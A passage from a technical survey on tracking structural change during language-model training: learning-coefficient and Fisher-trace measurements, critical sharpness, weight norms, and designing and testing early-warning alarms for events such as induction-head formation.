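An LLC for the whole model can't show where a change occurred. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduced two refinements. One lets the sampler vary only the parameters of a chosen component, such as an attention head, and holds the rest fixed. The other computes both the gradients and the losses on a chosen kind of text, such as code, instead of the training text. They can be used separately or together, for example to estimate how much a head's parameters matter for code.

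They applied these methods to the same kind of two-layer language model. The heads' LLC curves looked similar at first and then separated. A clustering algorithm grouped the heads by their curves, and the groups matched a classification based on what the heads did: attend to the previous token, attend to the current token, perform induction or predict multigrams (common sequences of tokens, possibly with gaps). In the second layer, heads that had memorized more multigrams tended to have higher LLCs, while induction heads and a head that matched brackets had lower ones. This fits the idea that a general rule takes less information to specify than a long list of sequences. Because the grouping used curves from the whole run, it doesn't show how early an observer could have identified each type.

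When LLCs were estimated on code instead of general text, the induction heads had higher values than the second-layer multigram heads. The two induction heads' LLCs, which were nearly equal on general text, differed on code. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues predicted that the head with the higher LLC on code was more specialized for patterns common in code. They tested this by removing each head and finding the tokens whose loss rose most. For the head with the higher LLC, these tokens more often involved punctuation and special characters. The evidence consists largely of selected examples, but it comes from a different method and agrees with the LLC results.

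The refined estimates also offer a possible explanation for LM3. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues estimated the two-layer model's LLC on data generated by a one-layer model to isolate simple multigrams. From about LM3, these estimates fell in all heads relative to estimates on the original text. In absolute terms, they fell in the first-layer multigram heads and rose in the second layer. The model may have been discarding some of its memorized simple sequences as combinations of heads in different layers began to handle longer ones. This would be consistent with a temporary drop in the overall LLC, but nobody has shown that it caused the drop.

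*Measuring Dead Directions* (2026) applied a restricted sampler to a small network and obtained a stable local learning coefficient estimate of 147 ± 2 for one MLP block. For a single inactive unit, the estimate was negative at every setting tried. Heads and blocks seem reasonable to monitor, but individual neurons may be too small.

### A test with runs where no transition occurs

All of these results come from models that underwent a transition. An unreviewed forum post describes a test that also includes models without one, and its results are much less encouraging. Its author trained a toy network with one hidden layer that compresses sparse features into two dimensions. The transition was a jump in the effective rank of the weight matrix from about 1.81 to 2.00, as the network started to use both dimensions fully.

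Of 20 runs with identical settings but different seeds, only about a quarter showed a clear plateau followed by a jump. In those runs, the LLC was consistently higher at the jump than at random points in the same run. At a feature sparsity of 0.3, the network keeps two features and makes no transition, yet its LLC drifted about three times as much as at 0.7, the standard setting, where jumps can occur. The LLC also showed no measurable response when features first emerged, around step 700, but did respond at the later jump in rank.

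If the result holds up, a large change in the LLC does not by itself show that a circuit has formed. The LLC responds to any change in how tightly the loss constrains the parameters, and an ordinary training run contains many such changes. However, changing the sparsity also changes the data and therefore the loss function. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) notes that estimates from differently trained models are directly comparable when computed with the same loss function. The threefold difference may therefore partly reflect a different loss surface.

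The post also measured total drift, whereas Hoogland and colleagues looked for plateaus. A run could drift far without producing a plateau, or produce several plateaus with little drift. To test the plateau method directly, one could apply it unchanged to the runs with and without a jump and count the boundaries in each. About three-quarters of the runs at the standard setting had no clean jump, so this comparison could use the same data distribution and SGLD settings throughout.

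## Learning-coefficient and curvature measurements in billion-parameter models

To test whether the LLC responds when a circuit forms in a large model, researchers need a circuit identified by other means. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, found one in Pythia-1B and compared it with the loss geometry at all 154 checkpoints. They separately measured the eight attention heads and one MLP in each of the model's 16 layers, for a total of 144 components.

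### A circuit for matching brackets

The circuit completes strings of nested brackets, such as "( [ ] )". Any closing bracket must match the most recent unmatched opening bracket. A simple algorithm does this with a stack, a list that grows with each opening bracket and shrinks with each closing one. Researchers therefore know exactly what a model must track at each position.

Pythia-1B only partly learned the task. With four types of bracket, its top prediction at the end of training was the correct closing bracket at 59.5 per cent of scored positions. Most of its errors were opening brackets, which are usually legal too. When Ji and colleagues compared only the four closing brackets, the correct one ranked first 86 per cent of the time.

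They located the circuit by setting each component's output to zero and then restoring components until the model regained 80 per cent of its preference for the correct bracket. They also used attention patterns, probes and further interventions to assign roles to 26 components:

1. The MLP and all eight heads in layer 0 encode the current token.
2. The MLPs in layers 1 to 5 and three heads update the stack.
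3. Five heads in layers 7, 9 and 14 read off which type of bracket is needed.
4. The MLP in layer 11 converts that type into a closing bracket.
5. The MLPs in layers 13 to 15 shape the final prediction.

To test this account, they removed the 24 directions that represent the stack from the components that write to it. Accuracy on new strings fell from 61.4 to 14.8 per cent. Removing 24 random directions instead left accuracy between 58.4 and 62.6 per cent.

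Probes alone would have given a misleading history of this circuit. On strings with two bracket types, a probe on layer 2 predicted nesting depth with an $R^2$ of 0.86 even before training. The model did have to learn the distance to the latest unmatched opening bracket, and the $R^2$ of a probe for that distance rose from 0.03 to 0.68 during training.

### The Fisher trace

For the geometric side of the comparison, Ji and colleagues measured how much small changes to a component's parameters alter the model's predictions. Let $u$ be such a change, with each weight measured in units of the typical size (root mean square) of the weights in its matrix. The effect of the change is

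$$K_c(u) = \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\big\|\,p_{\theta+u}(\cdot\mid x)\big),$$

where the KL divergence is the extra loss, in nats, from using the changed model to predict text that follows the original model's probabilities. It is zero when $u=0$ and never negative, so every checkpoint is an exact minimum of $K_c$. This avoids the downward slopes that can make ordinary LLC estimates negative partway through training. However, $K_c$ shows how tightly the model's current predictions constrain its parameters, whether or not those predictions are correct.

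For small changes, $K_c(u) \approx \tfrac12 u^\top F_c u$, where $F_c$ is the Fisher information matrix. The Fisher trace adds up the sensitivity to each parameter:

$$A_c = \tfrac12\,\mathrm{tr}\,F_c = \tfrac12\sum_i \mathbb{E}_x \sum_y p(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\partial \ln p(y\mid x)}{\partial u_i}\right)^2 .$$

The Fisher trace also depends on how confident the model is. Suppose a single parameter $w$ sets the probability of one of two tokens to $p = 1/(1+e^{-w})$. The Fisher information is then $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5 and about 0.01 when $p$ is 0.99. Growing confidence can therefore lower the trace of many components at once, even if the circuit stays the same.

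Developers can estimate the trace with forward passes alone. They add random noise of relative size $r$ to a component's weights, measure the KL divergence, average over many draws and divide by $r^2$. In Pythia-1B, the average divergence at $r = 0.025$ typically differed from its quadratic approximation by 0.04 per cent. One layer-7 head in the circuit had a trace of 0.050 at the end of training, so noise a tenth of the typical weight size would change the predictions by about 0.0005 nats.

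The choice of units can reverse the direction of a curve. Ji and colleagues measured every checkpoint in units of the final checkpoint's weight sizes, and the trace of the layer-2 MLP fell from 2.80 to 0.51 over training, but in units of each checkpoint's own weight sizes it rose from 0.13 to 0.51. Developers don't know the final weight sizes during a run, so they would have to take a fixed scale from an early checkpoint.

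### How far SGLD moves the weights

The usual LLC estimator needs samples close to the checkpoint. Ji and colleagues found that in Pythia-1B, SGLD moved far away from it.

The noise alone moves each parameter by about $\sqrt{\eta s}$ after $s$ steps of size $\eta$. Their first sweep covered every component at every checkpoint, using 160 steps of size $2.5\times10^{-5}$ per chain for each head. The typical displacement is therefore 0.063, larger than most of the weights. They then measured the displacement directly for five components and the whole model at four checkpoints, with two chains for each. They counted a chain as preserving the model's predictions only if the KL divergence stayed within 0.02 nats, accuracy stayed within 2 percentage points, and other conditions were met.

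| Settings | Median displacement, relative to typical weight size | Chains that preserved predictions | Whole-model loss on closing brackets (1.38 nats before sampling) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sweep: $n\beta = 1.77$, very weak localization | 4.76 | 0 of 48 | 10.56 |
| Standard library settings: $n\beta = 636$, $\gamma = 100$, $\eta = 10^{-5}$ | 2.96 | 0 of 48 | 0.81 |
| The same with $\eta = 10^{-4}$ | 6.88 | 0 of 48 | 3.42 |
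| Strong localization: $\gamma = 10^6$, $\eta = 10^{-7}$ | 0.08 | 48 of 48 | 1.41 |

In the first sweep, the noise left the model predicting little better than a uniform guess over Pythia's 50,304 possible tokens, with a loss of 10.56 nats compared with 10.83 for the guess. The loss gradient was about 100,000 times weaker than the noise at each step.

With the standard settings and the smaller step size, the loss fell below its starting value because the gradient steps fine-tuned the model on the small set of test strings. The LLC estimates were therefore mostly negative, with a median of −172.

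Strong localization kept the samples close to the checkpoint but left almost nothing to measure. Holding the displacement to 5 per cent of the typical weight size requires a $\gamma$ of about 700,000. With $n\beta$ at 636, a direction would then need a curvature of about 1,100 to contribute even 1/4 to the estimate. The pull towards the checkpoint overwhelms the gradient, so the samples come from the prior, a fixed cloud of Gaussian noise around the checkpoint. The average rise in loss over that cloud mainly reflects ordinary curvature, which developers can measure without running a chain.

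The whole-model results from the first sweep are the most worrying for monitoring. Across the 154 checkpoints, the LLC estimate had a 0.99 correlation with the negative loss. The sampled parameter settings had a very high loss at every checkpoint, so the gap between their loss and the checkpoint's mostly reflected the checkpoint's own loss. The LLC curve was therefore close to an upside-down loss curve, although the resemblance was weaker after step 2,000.

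After Ji and colleagues removed the trend over time, the estimates for single components still had a median correlation of 0.60 with the accuracy of the probe for distance to the opening bracket. But the inverse of a component's typical weight size, which takes almost no compute, reached 0.51. Between neighbouring checkpoints, changes in the SGLD estimate had a correlation of only 0.05 with changes in probe accuracy, so the estimate would be poor at detecting a sudden change in this representation.

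This is strong evidence against using plain SGLD with these settings on a model of this size. It doesn't rule out other samplers, including the preconditioned version that performed better on deep linear networks. With any sampler, developers should log its displacement relative to the weights and the KL divergence from the checkpoint alongside the LLC estimate.

### What remains of the LLC close to the checkpoint

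Ji and colleagues avoided the problem by drawing perturbations from a Gaussian of relative size $r$ and accepting only those that preserved the model's predictions. For larger inverse temperatures, written $\tau$ here in place of $n\beta$, they estimated the eigenvalues $\mu_i$ of the Fisher matrix and calculated the quadratic part of the LLC estimate directly. This is the contribution of a single curved direction under localization, with $\gamma = 1/r^2$, added up over all directions:

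$$q_c = \frac12\sum_i \frac{\tau r^2\mu_i}{1+\tau r^2\mu_i}.$$

When $\tau r^2$ is small, this is $\tau r^2$ times the Fisher trace. When $\tau r^2$ is large, it is about half the number of directions with curvature well above $1/(\tau r^2)$.

In Pythia-1B, the count kept growing as $\tau r^2$ increased, roughly as $(\tau r^2)^{0.6}$ between $10^4$ and $10^6$, and faster beyond that. It would have leveled off if a clear gap separated constrained directions from free ones. Without a plateau, any reported value depends on the chosen temperature.

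Within the region where predictions stayed the same, the LLC added almost nothing to ordinary curvature, although it was meant to improve on it by detecting directions in which the loss is flatter than a parabola. At $\tau r^2 = 10^4$, the quadratic formula typically missed 0.03 per cent of the LLC estimate.

### Comparing geometry with causal effects

Ji and colleagues measured a component's causal effect by setting its output to zero and recording the KL divergence from the intact model. They then tested whether the geometry and the causal effect changed at the same times, using partial rank correlations. These compare the order of the values after removing what the loss, weight size and training step predict.

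The median correlation between changes in the Fisher trace and changes in the causal effect from one checkpoint to the next was 0.51, and the correlation was positive for 97 per cent of components. A second set of strings gave similar results. The correlation between the levels of the two measures was only 0.15.

However, most of the agreement in changes came from a model-wide trend. The table compares each component's geometry with its own causal effect and with the causal effects of other components. The gain Fisher measures how sharply the KL divergence rises when a component's whole output is scaled slightly up or down. The direction count is $q_c$ at $\tau r^2 = 10^6$.

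| Measurement | Own causal effect | Own effect, circuit components only | Median effect across the model | Effect of a random other component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Gain Fisher | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Direction count | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.08 |

The Fisher trace tracked the median causal effect across the model almost exactly as well as it tracked the component's own effect. A developer who saw the trace change could infer that some components had become more or less important, but not which ones.

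The gain Fisher does identify individual components, as expected. Reducing a component's output by a small fraction is a mild form of removing it, so the gain Fisher should agree with measurements made by removing the component. It needs about two forward passes per component, while setting the output to zero needs one, but researchers don't have to choose a replacement for the missing output, a choice that can affect the result.

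The direction count is also specific to its component, but it tracks changes in the circuit components least well. Ji and colleagues explain this by noting that a component can gain influence without adding constrained directions. Suppose the model's output is normally distributed with a variance of 1 and a mean of $s\theta$, where $\theta$ is 1. The LLC is 1/2 for any nonzero $s$, but setting $\theta$ to zero has an effect of $s^2/2$, which grows ninefold when $s$ increases from 1 to 3.

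A component's Fisher trace can rise because of changes elsewhere in the network. Ji and colleagues combined parts of different checkpoints to separate the effect of a component's own weights from the effects of earlier and later layers. In the 33 components they tested, the late rise in the trace came mainly from earlier layers changing the component's input. Changes to the component's own weights would usually have lowered the trace.

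Adding up the results for single heads doesn't capture functions that the heads share. At step 32,000, removing all eight layer-0 heads together lowered the model's preference for the correct bracket by 2.80, but the effects of removing each one alone added up to only 0.08. Changes in the sum of the heads' Fisher traces correlated at 0.71 with changes in the sum of their individual effects, but at 0.03 with changes in their joint effect. If several heads can compensate for one another, their traces might not reflect a change in what the group does.

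### From bracket strings to natural text

At the final checkpoint, Ji and colleagues also tested whether the components with the highest LLC estimates mattered most. On bracket strings, the rankings by LLC estimate and by importance had a correlation of 0.64 across all 144 components (0.80 among MLPs and 0.51 among heads). On brackets in natural text, the correlation was 0.16 overall and slightly negative among heads.

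This fall may be partly because the natural text had only 177 closing brackets to score, compared with 5,493 in the synthetic strings. It may also be partly because Ji and colleagues had identified the circuit only on synthetic strings. The circuit evidently matters in natural text too, since removing the stack directions there lowered accuracy from 84 to 58 per cent.

Here too, the result depends on how the parameters are scaled. When every weight received noise of the same absolute size, instead of noise proportional to the typical weight in its matrix, the correlations were 0.86 on synthetic strings and 0.56 on natural text. These figures could partly reflect the difference between heads and MLPs, because an MLP has 16 times as many parameters as a head. Still, anyone who reports such a correlation should say how they scaled the parameters.

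The comparison covers one training run of one model and one artificial task. It supports using the Fisher trace as a rough measure of model-wide change. For detecting changes in a specific circuit, the results favour removing or scaling its components directly.

### Other applications at this scale

Ji and colleagues cite two other studies that used LLC methods on large models. One followed models through training, and the other examined a single trained model.

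In *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025), Urdshals, Lau and colleagues estimated the LLC of Pythia models with up to 6.9B parameters at various training checkpoints. They compared the estimates with how far they could compress each checkpoint before its loss rose by a set amount. Their compression methods included quantization and factorization, which replaces a large matrix with a product of smaller ones.

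The volume law that defines the LLC links it to compressibility. A dataset can be sent by first describing a model and then encoding the data with it. Describing the model takes about $-\ln V(\epsilon)$ nats, where $V(\epsilon)$ is the share of parameter settings within tolerance $\epsilon$. With $n$ data points, a sensible tolerance is proportional to $1/n$. Since $V(\epsilon)$ is roughly proportional to $\epsilon^\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the LLC, the description takes about $\lambda \ln n$ nats. A model with a higher LLC needs a longer description, so it should be harder to compress.

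The Pythia results agreed with this. Models with higher LLC estimates tended to be less compressible, and for quantization the relationship was linear over much of training. Urdshals and colleagues present compressibility as an independent check on LLC estimates in models whose true LLC is unknown.

Their study predates the criticism of the sampler and answers it only in part. Quantization doesn't use SGLD, so its agreement with the estimates suggests that they reflect something real about the model. But a shared trend could also produce this agreement. If a model becomes harder to compress as its loss falls, any estimate that changes with the loss will correlate with compressibility. A stronger test would compare changes between neighbouring checkpoints after removing the effect of the loss. Meanwhile, developers could log compressibility itself by rounding a copy of the weights to fewer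 bits and measuring how much the loss rises.

*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) studies a trained 9B reward model, which scores answers so that another model can learn from the scores. Reward models often prefer long or heavily formatted answers. To correct this, the researchers sampled parameter settings around the trained model and measured how the loss on each training example varied with the loss on a benchmark. If the two losses rise and fall together across the samples, giving the example more weight in training should lower the benchmark loss.

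They used these covariances, called susceptibilities, to reweight the training data and then retrained the model. Over five seeds, average accuracy on questions where the worse answer had the more elaborate style rose from 42.4 to 56.6 per cent. Accuracy on questions where style favoured the better answer fell from 87.6 to 73.6 per cent, so overall accuracy hardly changed. The data weights also helped models of 2B and 27B parameters without being recalculated.

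This is good evidence that samples around a large model can contain useful information about its training data. It doesn't show that the samples stay close to the checkpoint, or that an LLC curve would reveal when a circuit forms.

### Critical sharpness

Critical sharpness avoids sampling altogether. It measures how far the optimizer could move along its current update before the loss increased. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature*, define the critical learning rate for an update direction $\Delta\theta$ as

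$$\eta_c = \inf\{\eta>0 : L(\theta-\eta\,\Delta\theta) > L(\theta)\},$$

and the critical sharpness as $\lambda_c = 2/\eta_c$. The procedure starts from the previous measurement's value of $\eta_c$ and has two stages:

1. Double or halve the step size until the critical value lies between two step sizes, one that lowers the loss and one that raises it.
2. Test the midpoint, keep the half of the interval that contains the critical value, and repeat until the interval is narrow enough.

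Suppose the true critical learning rate is 0.0017 and the search starts at 0.001. The loss falls at 0.001 and rises at 0.002. Four more tests, at 0.0015, 0.00175, 0.001625 and 0.0016875, narrow the range to 0.0016875–0.00175. The midpoint gives a critical sharpness of about 1,160 after six forward passes in total. Kalra and colleagues report that five or six passes are usually enough, except for the first measurement, which may start from a poor guess.

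The more familiar measure is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which gives the curvature in the direction where the loss curves most sharply. Calculating it can take hundreds of iterations and requires second derivatives, which the fast attention code in modern training systems often doesn't support.

If the loss is approximately quadratic along the update, with gradient $g$ and Hessian $H$, then

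$$L(\theta-\eta\,\Delta\theta) \approx L(\theta) - \eta\,\Delta\theta^\top g + \tfrac12\eta^2\,\Delta\theta^\top H\,\Delta\theta .$$

The loss returns to its starting value when $\eta = 2\,\Delta\theta^\top g / \Delta\theta^\top H\Delta\theta$, so critical sharpness is approximately

$$\lambda_c \approx \frac{\Delta\theta^\top H\,\Delta\theta}{\Delta\theta^\top g}.$$

For ordinary gradient descent, where $\Delta\theta = g$, this is an average of the Hessian's eigenvalues, each weighted by the share of the gradient's squared length that lies along its eigenvector. If a loss has curvature 100 in one direction and 1 in another, and 10 per cent of the gradient's squared length lies in the first direction, the average is 10.9. If the gradient turns until that share is 50 per cent, the average rises to 50.5, although the curvature hasn't changed.

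This can make a gradual change look sudden. When Kalra and colleagues trained small image classifiers on the full dataset at every step, the largest eigenvalue rose gradually, but critical sharpness stayed almost constant at first and then jumped. With smaller batches, both rose gradually.

### New structure or the learning-rate schedule

Sharpness is closely tied to the learning rate $\eta$. In gradient descent without weight decay (a steady shrinking of the weights), a step starts to overshoot in the steepest direction when the curvature there exceeds $2/\eta$. Networks trained at a constant learning rate tend to grow sharper until they reach this limit and then hover around it, a state known as the edge of stability. For Adam, the optimizer that most language models use, the curvature is measured after rescaling each parameter, and the limit becomes

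$$\left(\frac{2}{\eta}-\gamma\right)\frac{1+\beta_1}{1-\beta_1},$$

where $\gamma$ is now the strength of weight decay and $\beta_1$ controls how much the optimizer relies on past gradients. In either case, lowering the learning rate allows the loss to become sharper.

Kalra and colleagues saw this clearly in GPT-style models whose learning rate rose, stayed constant and then fell. The largest eigenvalue went down during the rise, stayed near the limit during the constant phase and went up during the fall. Critical sharpness followed similar trends.

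They then measured critical sharpness on the public checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B. It fell rapidly early in training and rose throughout the rest of pretraining and mid-training. This was the first demonstration of such sharpening in a 7B language model, but one would expect the same pattern from the learning-rate schedule. After 2,000 warm-up steps, Ai2 lowered the learning rate along a curve that would have reached a tenth of the peak rate at 5 trillion tokens, but stopped pretraining at 4 trillion, when the rate was about 19 per cent of its peak. That reduction raises the stability limit on sharpness more than fivefold. Ai2 then reduced the rate to zero in mid-training.

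The schedule is therefore the most likely explanation for the long rise in OLMo 2 7B, and the curve gives no sign of a particular new circuit or ability. Developers can remove much of the schedule's effect by plotting $\eta/\eta_c$, the actual learning rate as a fraction of the critical one. If this ratio changes suddenly while the learning rate is constant, the cause could be a change in the model, an unusual batch or a shift in the update direction. Repeating the measurement on several batches would help rule out an unusual batch. To test the schedule's role directly, developers can train a short branch with a constant learning rate, as with slice losses.

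Critical sharpness is more clearly useful when developers change the training data. Kalra and colleagues took the update from a new data mix and measured how large a step would raise the loss on the old data. This relative version indicates how much the new training is likely to disturb what the model has already learned. They tested mixes of mathematics and pretraining text on OLMo 2 7B. When the mix was mostly mathematics, even fairly small steps raised the loss on pretraining text. Other tasks limited the step size once pretraining text made up most of the mix. The largest step that was safe for both pretraining text and the other tasks came at about 70 per cent pretraining text.

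They checked this by training for 1 billion tokens on each mixture. School mathematics scores were usually best with little pretraining text and a high learning rate, but general knowledge scores fell. The best compromise had about 60 per cent pretraining text, close to the prediction. The test was short and covered only one model, but the measurement could help developers choose a data mix before a training stage begins.

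### Weight norms and outliers

The cheapest measurements need only the parameters, with no text and no forward pass. Merrill (2024), in *Investigating pretraining dynamics and stability with OLMo checkpoints*, calculated several of them for Ai2's OLMo 7B 0724. For a set of $n$ weights $\theta_i$, the main statistics are

$$\text{size} = \sqrt{\tfrac1n\textstyle\sum_i\theta_i^2}, \qquad \text{max-sparsity} = \frac{\max_i|\theta_i|}{\mathrm{median}_i|\theta_i|}, \qquad \text{norm-sparsity} = \sqrt{n}\,\frac{\lVert\theta\rVert_2}{\lVert\theta\rVert_1}.$$

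Max-sparsity measures the most extreme weight, while norm-sparsity reflects the whole distribution. Norm-sparsity equals 1 if all the weights have the same magnitude and about 1.25 if they follow a normal distribution. For the four weights 1, 1, 1 and 5, max-sparsity is 5 and norm-sparsity is 1.32.

In OLMo 7B, the typical size of the weights fell steadily through pretraining, whereas earlier work on T5 had found growth. The largest weights moved further from the median over the same period. Norm-sparsity fell at first and began to rise after about 40,000 steps, except in the embedding layer, where it rose almost from the start.

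Merrill also measured activations by running 500 documents through each checkpoint. The typical size of the activations fell too, but levelled off in the last layer. A few dimensions grew much larger than the rest, mainly in the early layers. The embedding layer ended up with ten such outliers, while each layer after the twelfth had at most one.

Merrill was concerned about training stability. Small activations in early layers can produce large gradients, and very large values are hard to represent accurately in low-precision arithmetic. He suggests both may explain the instability Ai2 experienced with this model, but he didn't test this by changing either one.

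Training settings directly affect weight norms, as they do sharpness, which makes both less reliable as signs of structural change. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, decay alone would halve a weight in about 23,000 steps. A change in the learning rate will therefore bend the norm curve even if no circuit has formed. A sudden jump in one matrix's norm, or in the number of outliers, is more informative and worth following up with head scores or an ablation.

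Weight sizes are also worth saving because developers need them to choose the noise for a Fisher trace and to check whether SGLD has moved too far. They can help test whether a measurement that takes more compute adds anything, since the inverse of weight size came close to matching the SGLD estimates in Pythia-1B.

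## Turning a logged curve into an alarm

A jump in a weight norm or a head score may mean nothing, so developers need a rule for when a curve deserves attention and an estimate of how often that rule is wrong. The procedure has four steps:

1. Define the event by an absolute criterion, such as a loss at least 2 nats lower on repeated text than on new text, at two consecutive measurements.
2. Choose the indicator, its threshold and the measurement schedule on one set of training runs, then fix them in writing.
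3. Apply the rule to runs that played no part in choosing it, including some in which the event never occurs.
4. Report the lead time, the missed events and the false-alarm rate together.

### Events, lead time and false alarms

A fraction of a run's own maximum is a poor criterion for an alarm, because nobody knows the maximum until the run ends and a single outlier can change it. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) originally dated induction in Pythia models to the point where the score passed half its maximum, but switched to absolute criteria after a late outlier in one model spoiled that definition.

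The lead time is the number of steps from the alarm to the event. If the alarm is at step 5,200 and the event is at step 6,100, the lead time is 900 steps. Under Howe's scoring rules, each run may have only one alarm, an alarm after the event gets no lead time, and an event without an alarm is a miss.

The false-alarm rate is the share of event-free runs in which the alarm sounds. It can be much higher than the chance of a false alarm at a single check. If that chance is 0.1 per cent and each run has 1,000 independent checks, 63 per cent of event-free runs would have at least one false alarm.

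Testing an alarm requires runs without the event, because even an alarm that doesn't depend on the model's behavior can give a long lead in runs where the event occurs. In Howe's main experiment, the event occurred between steps 5,650 and 7,400. An alarm set to sound at step 4,675 in every run would have given at least 975 steps of warning before each event, but it would also have sounded in every run where the event never came.

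Developers also need many of these runs. If an alarm stays silent in 10 out of 10, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 26 per cent (the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence). Lowering that limit to 5 per cent takes 59 silent runs. Howe counts runs that ended too soon for the event to occur separately from runs in which it was impossible, because an alarm in a run that ended too soon may have been right.

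### Detecting a change in a noisy curve

A fixed threshold suits an indicator whose level has a clear meaning, such as a head's attention to the preceding token. Losses and curvature drift throughout training, so developers have to compare each measurement $x_t$ with the value $\hat x_t$ expected from earlier runs or the recent trend. Dividing the difference by its usual standard deviation $s$ gives $z_t = (x_t-\hat x_t)/s$.

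Change-point detection looks for a lasting shift in these values. The cumulative-sum method, or CUSUM, adds up the deviations:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + z_t - k),$$

and sounds the alarm when $S_t$ exceeds a limit $h$. The allowance $k$ makes the sum drift back to zero when nothing has changed. Take $k = 0.5$ and $h = 5$, and suppose six successive values of $z_t$ are 0.2, 1.4, 0.9, 1.8, 1.6 and 2.1. The sum goes 0, 0.9, 1.3, 2.6, 3.7, 5.3, so the alarm sounds at the sixth check, although no single value was remarkable.

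With independent, normally distributed noise, this CUSUM detector takes an average of about 10 checks to detect a lasting shift of one standard deviation, compared with 44 for a rule that triggers on a single value above 3. False alarms are similarly rare, at about one every 930 checks for CUSUM and one every 740 for the simple threshold.

In training noise, neighbouring measurements tend to resemble each other and extreme values are common, so it is safer to set $h$ by running the detector on curves from normal runs until the average time between false alarms is acceptable. *Coupling Precipitation Forecasting and Early Warning with Reverse-Martingale Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) does this for weather forecasts, calibrating every detector to the same average time between false alarms on held-out data without a change. This prevents a detector from looking quicker just because its threshold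 is looser.

The expected value has to come from data available at the time, so an alarm cannot smooth the curve using later checkpoints, as the procedure for LLC stage boundaries does. Known changes, such as a new data mix, also call for resetting the sum and using a new expected curve.

### Watching many curves at once

If developers log 200 independent indicators, each with a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm at each check, they should expect about two false alarms per check on average, and 87 per cent of checks will have at least one. A large model has thousands of attention heads, so a plot of every head score will nearly always contain something that looks like an event.

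The simplest correction divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. To keep the expected number of false alarms at 0.05 over 1,000 checks of 200 indicators, each test needs an error rate of 0.05/200,000, or 1 in 4 million. If the noise is normally distributed, this raises the threshold from 2.3 standard deviations to about 5. The alarm would then miss small changes, and a handful of runs is too few to verify such a low error rate.

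Real indicators are also correlated. A change in the learning rate can move hundreds of them at once, so false alarms tend to come in clusters. Developers can take a set of normal runs, record the most extreme value of $z_t$ that any indicator reached in each, and set a common threshold above most of these values. They can also let only a few indicators, chosen before the run, trigger the alarm, and use the rest to investigate it. Requiring two consecutive crossings reduces false alarms when noise is independent between checks, but helps much less when a fluctuation lasts for several checks.

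### A forecast tested on 30 seeds

Howe applied this kind of procedure to induction heads. The study is a single-author preprint, and its main results come from two-layer transformers trained on artificial languages. It is mainly useful as an example of how to test an alarm.

In the first language, each token depends mostly on the one before it. Passages repeat at varying distances, so a model can't copy them just by looking back a fixed number of positions. Howe trained 30 models that differed only in their random seed. The event occurred when the copy advantage (the benefit from having seen a random sequence before) was at least 2 nats at two consecutive measurements. The alarm sounded when the highest previous-token score in the first layer reached 0.10.

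The alarm came before the event in all 30 runs. The median lead was 975 steps (range 825 to 1,125), about 15 per cent of the time induction took to appear. The alarm times and event times had a rank correlation of 0.977 (95 per cent interval 0.911 to 0.995), so runs with earlier alarms also tended to learn induction earlier. By contrast, a formula that Aoyama and Wilcox published in 2025 uses settings such as the batch size to predict when induction will appear, so it would give the same prediction for every seed.

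A rule based on the training loss had the same rank correlation but a median lead of only 50 steps, and in the worst case it raised the alarm 25 steps after the event. It ranked the runs well because it detected induction as it was happening. Howe had planned to compare the rules by rank correlation alone and acknowledges this was a mistake. Howe also chose the loss threshold with hindsight to show that rule at its best. A higher threshold might have given more warning but a lower correlation.

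Howe used split-conformal calibration to turn the alarm into a forecast with a margin of error. This method measures the forecast errors in one set of runs and makes the interval wide enough to cover a chosen share of them. With 15 calibration runs and a target of 90 per cent, the width depends on the largest error. The forecast was that induction would appear 975 steps after the alarm, give or take 150, and this held for all 15 remaining runs. The event times spanned 1,750 steps, so a 300-step interval is more informative than knowing only when induction usually appears.

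Howe also trained 15 models that could not develop induction. Ten were trained on the same language without any repetition, which removed the benefit of induction, and five had only one layer. The alarm did not go off for any of them. Howe had expected it to go off for the ten trained without repetition, but their previous-token scores never rose above 0.061.

For the blind tests, Howe fixed the rule and every constant before training new models, then scored them once.

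| Test | Runs with induction | Event within forecast interval | Median lead (steps) | False alarms in blocked runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original setup | 30 | 15 of 15 held-out runs | 975 | 0 of 15 |
| Blind: wider model, less repetition | 10 | 10 of 10 | 1,012 | 0 of 3 |
| Blind: new language of the same type | 10 | 9 of 10 | 988 | 0 of 3 |
| Language that rewards previous-token heads, simple rule | 10 | — | — | 10 of 10 |
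| The same language, combined rule | 10 | — | 1,900 | 0 of 10 |
| Blind: new learning rate, proportional interval | 5 | 5 of 5 | — | 0 |

Howe recorded the rules before each test in a public code repository rather than an independent registry, so an outside replication would be very useful. The samples are also small. Five successes out of five are compatible with a true coverage as low as 55 per cent.

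### Where the simple rule failed

The previous-token head was a good warning sign partly because, in the first language, such a head was useful only for induction. Howe therefore designed a language in which the preceding token helps to predict the next one even when nothing repeats. When ten models were trained on it without the repetition needed for induction, the simple rule gave a false alarm in all ten, between steps 650 and 4,400.

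Ordinary text resembles this second language more than the first. For instance, the likely next word after "the" depends on whether the word before "the" was "in" or "during". A previous-token head helps with such predictions even without induction, so its appearance in a real language model is weak evidence that induction will follow.

Howe fixed this by requiring both the previous-token signal and an early, partial rise in copying at the same measurement. The combined rule gave no false alarms in the ten blocked runs or in the ten runs without repetition in the first language. In ten models that learned induction, it ranked the event times perfectly, with leads of 1,525 to 2,100 steps. Neither signal was reliable alone, since the copying measure also gave brief false alarms in two of these ten models.

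The two signals may contribute differently in each language. In the first, the partial rise in copying had almost no correlation with the date of induction (−0.03), so the timing must have come from the previous-token head. In the second, previous-token heads formed early for other reasons, which suggests that the copying measure determined when most of the combined alarms went off. A developer can't assume that either pattern will hold in natural text.

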